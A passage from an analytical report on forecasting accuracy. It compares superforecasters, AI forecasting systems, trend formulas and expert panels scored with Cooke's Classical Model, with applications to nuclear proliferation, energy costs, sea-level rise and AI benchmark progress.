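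In the same data, averages of enough forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base-rate rule on every topic and at every horizon, and pooling helped most at 25 years. A formula for combining different pieces of evidence did best at 5 and 10 years, while simple averaging did slightly better at 25. One explanation is that forecasters had real information about the nearer dates, but their disagreement about the distant one was mostly random error.

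Tetlock also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war. Proliferation specialists put the chance of one within 10 years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. At 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would not help anyone choose a probability for the 100-year question. An organiser using short-range records to judge long-range AI forecasts could face the same difficulty.

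Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these curves, even at 100 years, proliferation specialists would beat someone who always answers 50%. But always answering 50% is a poor strategy for rare events. It scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.12 scored over 25 years by predicting that no country would declare itself a nuclear power.

### Who chooses the questions?

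Tournament organisers can make forecasters look skilled or hopeless by choosing easy or hard questions. Almost anyone could have predicted that Iceland would not build a nuclear bomb, for example. Sceptics say that Tetlock skewed his results by choosing slow-moving subjects, and that the period was also calm. Organisers can also make experts' advantage look larger by comparing them with a less knowledgeable group.

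Tetlock and colleagues accept, as they had from the start, that they chose favourable questions. But they reject the idea that specialists did well only by dismissing obvious cases such as Sweden and Brazil. The specialists were still ahead when the researchers counted only the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers. That comparison is a little unfair because it rewards anyone who gives high probabilities. But the specialists also kept their lead when the researchers added Iran, and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, which had worried monitoring agencies but never declared themselves nuclear powers.

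Researchers usually avoid biased selection by drawing questions at random from all those that matter, but nobody knows how to define that set. Tetlock and colleagues propose that each side nominate difficult but fair questions for the other and say in advance how much the results would change its mind. For example, sceptics might expect expertise to have an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while optimists might expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect on nuclear weapons was 0.4, which is four standard deviations from the sceptics' figure and about 1.3 from the optimists'.

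The optimists and sceptics did not agree on this test beforehand, and the 0.4 comes from the questions that the sceptics object to, so it is not strong evidence for the optimists. It is also the better of two results, since border expertise had no detectable effect. The reply is therefore a good answer to the objection that the specialists were lucky, but not to the objection that the organisers chose topics on which experts could do well.

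The objection applies equally to tournaments about AI. Organisers need questions they can state precisely and resolve soon, which favours benchmark scores and company announcements over changes in who holds power.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

The dispute about ForecastBench also concerns question selection. The benchmark has "dataset questions", which apply templates to statistics such as share prices and economic indicators, and "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that LLMs would match them in November 2026.

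AI systems caught up sooner than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first to do so. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. This does not prove that they are equally accurate, and the institute says only that parity is "likely". The newest models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable as the 2024 human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

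Good Judgment objects that many of the market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and would prefer questions that decision-makers want answered. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market, because the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none had beaten the market price it was given. The closest two were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. The suspected copying weakens the claim that AI systems forecast these questions independently, but the superforecasters did not clearly improve on the price either.

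Good Judgment offers a counterexample about interest rates. Before the US central bank's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and that of an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was at one point below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but a single meeting shows little, because certainty always gets the best score when it turns out to be right. The company says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be better evidence.

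Other claims of parity come from tests on questions that had already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. Such tests are fast because nobody has to wait for the outcome, but the answers can leak. A search might return an article updated after the event, or the model might have learned the outcome in training. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of questions, a system that would otherwise score 0.111 would score 0.108. The system's developers found leaks in less than 2% of search results, but a single question can involve many searches.

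Live tests avoid this problem. In the FutureEval series, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best AI bots on unresolved questions, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

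Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average scores:

| Round | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 would mean that they gave it 59.8%. The 2024 rounds contained only yes-or-no questions, and the Pros tend to have a larger lead on other types, so the worse scores in 2025 do not necessarily mean that the bots had got worse.

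Wilson published the summer results on 1 December 2026. The Pros' remaining lead is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Pooling more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, presumably because most were much weaker than the top ten.

Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks that AI is now close to the best humans, but he compares these contests to exhibition matches. An experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, he had written a year earlier that AI could not compete. He notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the contests no longer compare bots only with unaided humans.

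The blogger Scott Alexander puts more weight on trading profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company told him its system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Copying market prices would hardly explain such a profit, but people who lose money this way are less likely to talk about it. By November, Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

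The evidence better supports the claim that AI systems equal human forecasters than the claim that they beat them, at least on questions that resolve within months. Even parity makes a large practical difference. De Neufville says that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so organisers now need a reason to convene a human panel for short-range questions.

### Is there a ceiling?

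AI forecasters might soon level off slightly above the best humans, or they might keep improving. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* treats the outcome as a test of how predictable the world is. If the best humans are already near the limit of what can be predicted, AI systems will soon reach it. The essay gives about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond human level.

Forecasting accuracy must have some limit. If an event has a 70% chance, given everything anyone could know beforehand, the best possible forecast is 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, however intelligent the forecaster. But nobody can observe the true chance, so researchers have to infer the limit from where forecasters stop improving.

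Daniel Reeves thinks forecasting accuracy is near its limit. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets reduced error by only about 3% compared with simple statistical models for American football, and by 6% for film revenues. The essay replies that sport is unusually difficult to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close. Reeves and his co-authors had considered this and rescored only the games between winning and losing teams, but the markets' advantage was still small. The essay also notes that Metaculus Pros improve on a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the football markets. The limit in football therefore does not apply to questions about world events.

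The essay uses three analogies, including the lead that chess programs gained over human champions, to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. On a scale where Pros score about 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, the analogies give ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. If a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that then happens, forecasters at these levels would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. The essay describes its inputs as approximate and partly guessed, and forecasting may not resemble chess. Even the highest ceiling would leave a lot of uncertainty about most events.

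A plateau at about the human level would be hard to interpret. AI systems learn from text that people wrote, read the same news as human forecasters and often see the same market prices, so they might stop improving there because they lack new information. Reeves's view would gain more support if systems with very different methods and sources all stopped at the same score, and if more research no longer helped them.

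Continued improvement would be easier to interpret. It would show that human panels had overlooked available information, and some questions that now look unknowable would move into the middle band, at least for AI forecasters. The essay suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may be one of these questions, because someone who fully understood AI and economics could work out the answer. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws and strikes that nobody has planned yet, which makes the question look more like the border questions than the nuclear ones.

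Better scores on questions that resolve within months would not settle that disagreement. Forecasts that an AI system makes today for 25 years ahead will not resolve until 2051, and developers cannot test it on questions from 1997 instead, because its training data already includes the outcomes.

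## Expert elicitation in engineering, climate and energy

Engineers and climate scientists often need estimates of quantities that nobody will observe for decades, such as how much Antarctic ice will melt by 2100. Because they cannot score experts on those estimates in time, Roger Cooke's Classical Model scores them on seed questions, which come from the same field but have answers that can be checked. Nuclear regulators and the World Health Organization have used the method, and it guided decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during a volcanic eruption that lasted more than twenty years. These studies are probably the best evidence on whether skill at seed questions is worth measuring.

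### Scoring experts on ten seed questions

Each expert gives three numbers for every quantity. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first number (the 5th percentile), a 50% chance of falling below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of falling below the third (the 95th percentile). In one American study, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. An expert might answer 50, 150 and 400. The true number was 200, between this expert's median and 95th percentile.

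The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5%. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the ranges in about those proportions. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the mismatch with the formula

2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true values that fell into range *i*, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the expert gave to that range. The result is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians commonly use to test such mismatches. The calibration score is the chance that an expert with correct probabilities would show a mismatch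 at least this large through bad luck.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

| Range | Expected true values | Expert A | A's contribution | Expert B | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 1.39 | 3 | 10.75 |
| 5th percentile to median | 4.5 | 4 | −0.94 | 2 | −3.24 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 5 | 1.05 | 2 | −3.24 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10.75 |
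| Total | 10 | 10 | 1.50 | 10 | 15.0 |

Expert A's total of 1.50 gives a calibration score of about 0.68, and Expert B's total of 15.0 gives about 0.002. Expert B's 90% ranges missed six of the ten true values, where a well-calibrated expert would miss about one, so B was badly overconfident.

Smaller differences in score mean much less. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that nobody can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall into some ranges. They also describe two imaginary experts who give the same outer bounds on every question. One scores 0.83. The other scores only 0.39 because four of their medians exactly match the true values. The formula counts those four values as falling in the lower range, which then holds too many. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any score above about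 0.05 as good.

Because calibration alone does not reward narrow ranges, the model also calculates an information score. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the range of the panel's answers, plus a small margin. For a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while answers of 40, 50 and 60, which span half the width, score 1.14. Experts can raise their information score by giving ranges narrower than their real uncertainty, but more true values will then fall outside those ranges and their calibration score will drop sharply.

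An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If Expert A's information score is 0.55 and Expert B's is 1.14, the products are about 0.37 and 0.002, so B gets about 0.5% of the weight even though B's ranges are half as wide as A's. The model gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the panel's combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

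Finally, the analyst averages the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can give very misleading results. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their percentiles gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Averaging their distributions gives a range from 0 to 11. On the ground beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

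### Does the weighting earn its cost?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Organisers had vetted and recruited these experts for their knowledge of subjects such as volcanoes, air traffic control and hospital infections.

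Panels did far better than their members. In 74 studies that Hanea and Nane examined, only 6.7% of the combined distributions, a third of which weighted every expert equally, scored below 0.05. Overconfident experts often give narrow ranges that differ from one another, so the combined distribution is wide enough to contain the truth. Recording the members' ranges and averaging them properly therefore removes much of their overconfidence before anyone calculates a weight.

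In Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighted panels beat equal-weighted ones in 32 of 33 studies when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the panels. A fairer test holds some seed questions back. For example, with ten seed questions, an analyst can set the weights on eight and test the panel on the other two, repeating this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. In this kind of test, weighted panels won in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies in the later analysis.

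The weighted panels won these comparisons, which were scored on the product of calibration and information, because they were more informative. On held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated panel. But in Colson and Cooke's data the weighted panels were about twice as informative. Weighting therefore gives much narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration. That suits many purposes, though someone deciding how high to build a sea wall might prefer the wider range.

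Most of the improvement in central estimates comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging their whole distributions, before any weighting by performance. When analysts simply averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.46 times that of an equal-weighted average of whole distributions and 1.65 times that of a weighted average. Using whole distributions therefore reduced the error by about a third, and weighting reduced the remaining error by about 12%.

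Researchers have argued about the held-back tests for years. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, used the rest to set the weights, and found that weighted panels won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. They imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. If ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted panel gives the removed toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Removing one of the heads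 likewise lowers the panel's estimate for heads to 32%.

This objection seems fair, and holding back a fifth of the questions reduces the problem. Cooke invented the method and has co-written much of the work defending it, but its defenders also publish failures. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, the weighted panel performed worse than the equal-weighted one however many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

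Cooke and colleagues also checked whether differences between experts might be luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, each time giving every imaginary expert a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If real experts differed only by luck, about two or three of the 49 real panels would have a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at stating ranges, but the shuffling test, like the held-back tests, uses only seed questions. The questions that organisers care about rarely resolve, so almost nobody has checked whether the same experts are better at those.

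Organisers also need specialists to help write good seed questions, and those specialists cannot then join the panel. Interviewing experts one at a time takes time and money. Cooke and colleagues think the hardest part is finding analysts who know enough statistics and can explain the method to the experts and to the officials who commissioned the study.

Hanea and Nane accept that equal weighting often does well when only a central estimate matters, but recommend unequal weights when the width of the range matters too. They warn that if every expert is badly calibrated, the model may give all the weight to the least bad one, and equal weights are then much safer. An organiser with a small budget would probably do better to spend it on getting ranges from every expert than on calculating weights.

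### Experts against cost curves

None of these comparisons includes a trend line. Comparisons of energy cost forecasts can, because researchers have decades of prices and dozens of old expert forecasts. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The paper lists shared information, herding and vested interests among the reasons experts may be biased.

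Two simple formulas offer an alternative to expert forecasts of technology costs. Wright's law assumes that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, while Moore's law assumes a fixed percentage fall each year. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling and cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law puts the cost after ten years at 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its starting value. Moore's law gives the same result with a fall of 10.6% a year. The two forecasts differ only if cumulative production starts growing at a faster or slower rate.

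Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of these formulas in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They made forecasts using only the data available at various past dates, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen.

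The formulas did better than the experts. Their 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Both methods gave median forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies, so progress was faster than either the past trend or the experts had suggested. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change in the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces.

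Experts might have been expected to foresee some of those policies, which makes the result worse for the panels. But the sample was small, with six related technologies over at most ten years, and the period was one of unusually fast change. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from the climate research centre CMCC, the researchers say that it does not show that formulas are better in most cases, and that experts are often the only source of information on a technology too new to have data. The test could cover only technologies with a price record. For those, the question of cost within ten years looks settled, even though the formulas were wrong too.

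Experts may have social reasons to be cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost within ten years, although the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. But an organiser cannot correct for this caution by shifting every forecast towards faster progress, because that would have improved the solar forecasts but made the old nuclear forecasts even worse.

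Using the formulas also involves judgment. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of water electrolysis, finds that projections can differ materially even when they assume the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. Forecasters have to decide, for example, whether experience in one region, or with one variant of the technology, lowers costs for the others, and several answers are defensible. Extending an AI trend requires similar choices about which models, tests and years to include.

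### Better ways to ask

Experts' overconfidence depends partly on how organisers question them. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) combines data from 19 elicitations in which 215 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. It measures uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles divided by the median. After allowing for differences between technologies and experts, ranges were about 33% wider when experts answered in person than by post or online. Interviewers can ask what might make a cost far higher or lower, a question usually missing from web forms. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than experts from industry.

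Wider ranges are better only if they contain the true value more often, which can't be checked until these costs are known in 2030. Given how often experts' ranges have been too narrow, the interviews were probably an improvement. Online surveys are much cheaper and can reach far more people, but an organiser who uses one to ask about AI should expect ranges that are too narrow.

A hybrid method alternates between engineers who know the technology and specialists in how people adopt technologies and how governments regulate them. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help, but the study did not show that the briefings improved accuracy. The method addresses one likely cause of errors in energy forecasts, which is that policies and markets changed faster than people expected. It might suit AI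 panels, whose members may know a lot about training models but little about hospitals or courts.

Another approach is to ask experts about something they can judge directly and leave the forecasting to a formula. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customers need them customised. The researchers then matched the ratings with the rates at which the costs of similar technologies had fallen. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. That is only three technologies, and wide ranges can overlap with actual costs even when the forecasts are not informative. Still, the division of labour is promising, and it resembles the idea that specialists on nuclear proliferation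 were most useful for knowing which variables to check.

### Ice sheets, where the models disagree

Cost curves extrapolate from past records, and there is no record of a large part of Antarctica's ice collapsing. Physical models are an alternative, but their projections vary widely. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* compares projections of how much Antarctic ice will add to sea levels by 2100, and the central estimates run from about 2 cm to 105 cm. The two highest, 64 and 105 cm, come from the same model, which includes the collapse of tall ice cliffs. The two estimates differ because the modellers tuned it to different estimates of how high the sea stood in the Pliocene, about three million years ago.

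Coastal planners have to make decisions before the models agree. As scientists became more aware of the models' limitations, Jonathan Bamber, Willy Aspinall and colleagues turned to expert panels that used the Classical Model. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which builds on one of these panels, gives the same reason for using experts. The first panel had 10 experts and 11 seed questions, and a 2018 panel had 20 experts and 16 seed questions.

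Critics have raised several objections, including Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal's claim that the first panel weighted experts partly by how confident they said they were. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke reply that they collected these self-assessments but never used them, and weighted the experts by their answers to seed questions.

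A more serious problem is that three percentiles do not determine a distribution. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* finds that Antarctic projections depend considerably on which shape the analyst assumes, especially for the extreme outcomes that matter most when building a flood barrier. With a bell curve, the 90% range for Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 was 14 to 55 cm. Adding measurements and geological evidence narrowed it only to 15 to 55 cm, so the experts' answers were consistent with that evidence.

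*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* suggests that expert assessments can be valuable when organisers can use seed questions to check the experts against known data, but that this is difficult for processes that nobody has observed and few people understand. The paper notes that scientists were overconfident even about physical constants such as the speed of light, and that sea-level projections have moved further apart in recent decades as knowledge has grown. It also cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that expert knowledge about sea levels fits too many probability distributions for analysts to choose just one.

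The weights in the 2018 panel were unstable as well. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one calculation, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. A different choice of seed questions could therefore have made the estimate depend entirely on a different expert. The experts' published range is still a better guide to expert opinion than any single model, but seed questions about today's ice cannot show who is right about ice cliffs collapsing in 2090.

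### What would serve as a seed question for AI?

Hanea and colleagues want organisers to define the decision, work out which quantities it depends on and find out what data already exist before inviting any experts. Their advice and the sea-level criticisms together give some reasons not to elicit judgments at all: a measurement or a good trend is available, no suitable experts exist, or there are no known data to test experts against. The first reason applies to solar costs, and the last nearly applies to the distant future of the ice sheets. Any of the three can apply to questions about AI.

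Hanea and Nane classify seed questions by whether they concern the same subject as the real question or a neighbouring one, and by whether the answer lies in the future or already exists where the experts cannot see it. Suppose that an organiser wants to know what share of a set of realistic hacking exercises the best AI model will complete at the end of 2028. The seed questions might be:

| | Answer arrives after the interview | Answer exists but is unpublished |
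|---|---|---|
| Same subject | The share that a model due next month completes | The share that a laboratory's unreleased model completed in a confidential test |
| Neighbouring subject | Next month's best score on a programming test | An unpublished score on a programming test |

The best seed questions are on the same subject as the elicitation and will be answered in the future. Questions on a neighbouring subject that already have answers are a last resort. Seed questions are easier to find for AI than for glaciology, because new models appear every few months, and laboratories and outside testers hold many unpublished results. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a one-day workshop, and an AI organiser could probably find 15 about capabilities within weeks.

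The calibration formula treats seed questions as independent, but AI scores tend to rise together. If next month's model is unexpectedly strong, its scores may exceed an expert's 95th percentile on all ten tests. The formula's total would then be 20 × ln 20, or about 60, and the expert's calibration score would be less than one in a billion, although the expert had in effect made a single mistake. An expert who always predicts rapid progress would score well for the same reason. Organisers should draw seed questions from several models, dates and kinds of task, and should distrust weights based on one release.

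Many of the AI questions that officials ask, such as "What is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030?", also have the wrong form for the usual Classical Model, because they call for a probability rather than percentiles for a quantity. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two types of question. They see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to carry over to another, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other.

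Skill may not carry over between subjects either. Predicting the losses from AI-assisted fraud in 2030 requires knowledge of criminals, banks and police forces as well as of models. Organisers could base seed questions on recent fraud figures, and Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels when a problem spans several disciplines. For harms without precedent, organisers would have to rely on questions about neighbouring subjects. When a known parasite appeared in a new species of oyster, biologists asked about other pairings of parasite and oyster. Organisers might similarly ask about an earlier, weaker AI model. However, Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects, and extrapolation would be hard for an AI system that behaves unlike its predecessors.

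Organisers of AI panels could use seed questions to test whether they need the panel. The Classical Model can score any source of percentiles, so organisers could score a trend line with error bars on the same seed questions as the experts and weight both by their scores. If the trend received most of the weight on questions about capabilities, organisers could use it for those questions and keep the experts for questions that have no trend.

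## Forecasts about AI that have been checked

Some probability forecasts about AI are now old enough to score, and most of them come from three exercises. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. Around the beginning of 2025, the online publication AI Digest invited people to forecast the coming year. Since June 2025 the institute has also put questions to a standing panel of experts every month. These exercises let us compare panels with trend lines on questions about AI, as well as on solar costs and national borders.

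### The 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they deliberated in four stages and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

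Four of the resolved questions asked how well AI systems would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
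| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 7% chance is not necessarily wrong when it happens. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so both groups may have made a single mistake that affected all four forecasts. If the outcomes were independent, the probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which would be strong evidence that both groups forecast badly.

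Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where both groups expected too little progress, and less accurate on climate technology, where both expected too much. For example, climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The AI results therefore don't show that specialists are better at forecasting technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups did about equally well, and both were far ahead of a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

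Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median forecast raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This is one of the most important results for anyone thinking of convening an AI panel, but the simple rules probably gained much of their lead on subjects other than AI. In its summary, the institute gives one comparison for all subjects together and describes the trend rule only as an algorithm that extrapolated the current trend. It explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The AI outcomes fit neither description. A rule that assumed no change would have missed the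 rise in all three benchmark scores and would have forecast no Olympiad gold.

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of yearly growth in AI spending with extrapolations by the research group Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected growth of 6 to 11% a year and the experts 6 to 20%, while the extrapolated trends gave 34 to 91%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, 34% by 4.3 and 91% by more than 25. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, some of the tournament's forecasts about the inputs to AI training were already out of date by 2023. The panel was much too cautious about spending, though the extrapolated range is too wide to be of much use to a planner.

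The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy might show whose views on long-range risk to trust, but it did not. However, 38 questions are a crude measure of skill, especially as several depended on the same surprise, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. More questions will resolve in 2030.

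### Forecasting next year's scores

AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through the social network X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. They were a self-selected group who followed the field closely, quite unlike the eminent researchers a government might invite.

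Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting scores:

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
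| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, zero is the performance of the code that a model starts with and 1 is that of human experts.

These are good forecasts. The medians were far closer to the results than a prediction of no change would have been on every benchmark except SWE-Bench Verified after o3, where the median missed by seven points and a prediction of no change would have missed by nine. On Cybench, forecasters expected the score to rise 27 points, but it rose 47. Some thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, and others judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend.

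The near-perfect match on FrontierMath was partly luck. People who answered before o3 gave a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it, so the pooled figure fell between the two. The measurements were also not quite consistent, because the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests and the final score from Epoch AI, whose tests of o3 produced at most 18.7%. Other benchmarks had similar problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks. Some respondents forecast a RE-Bench score above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on its tasks, so presumably they had not checked what was possible.

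Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each quantity. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, or 81% on average. Three-quarters of the experts in Cooke and colleagues' 49 studies were badly calibrated, but the two figures measure different things. Cooke's panels answered many separate questions, while here more than 100 people gave intervals for the same five outcomes. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, nearly all of their intervals might have missed.

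Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later, but the small difference in accuracy between the groups was well within chance (*p* = 0.39). A person's record on next year's scores was therefore little evidence of whether their longer forecast was right, though it can still identify people who are good at forecasting benchmark scores. Staff of the AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 ranked forecasters, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The one who came 41st had answered before o3, and ranked 8th among the 138 who had done so.

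### A panel of prominent experts

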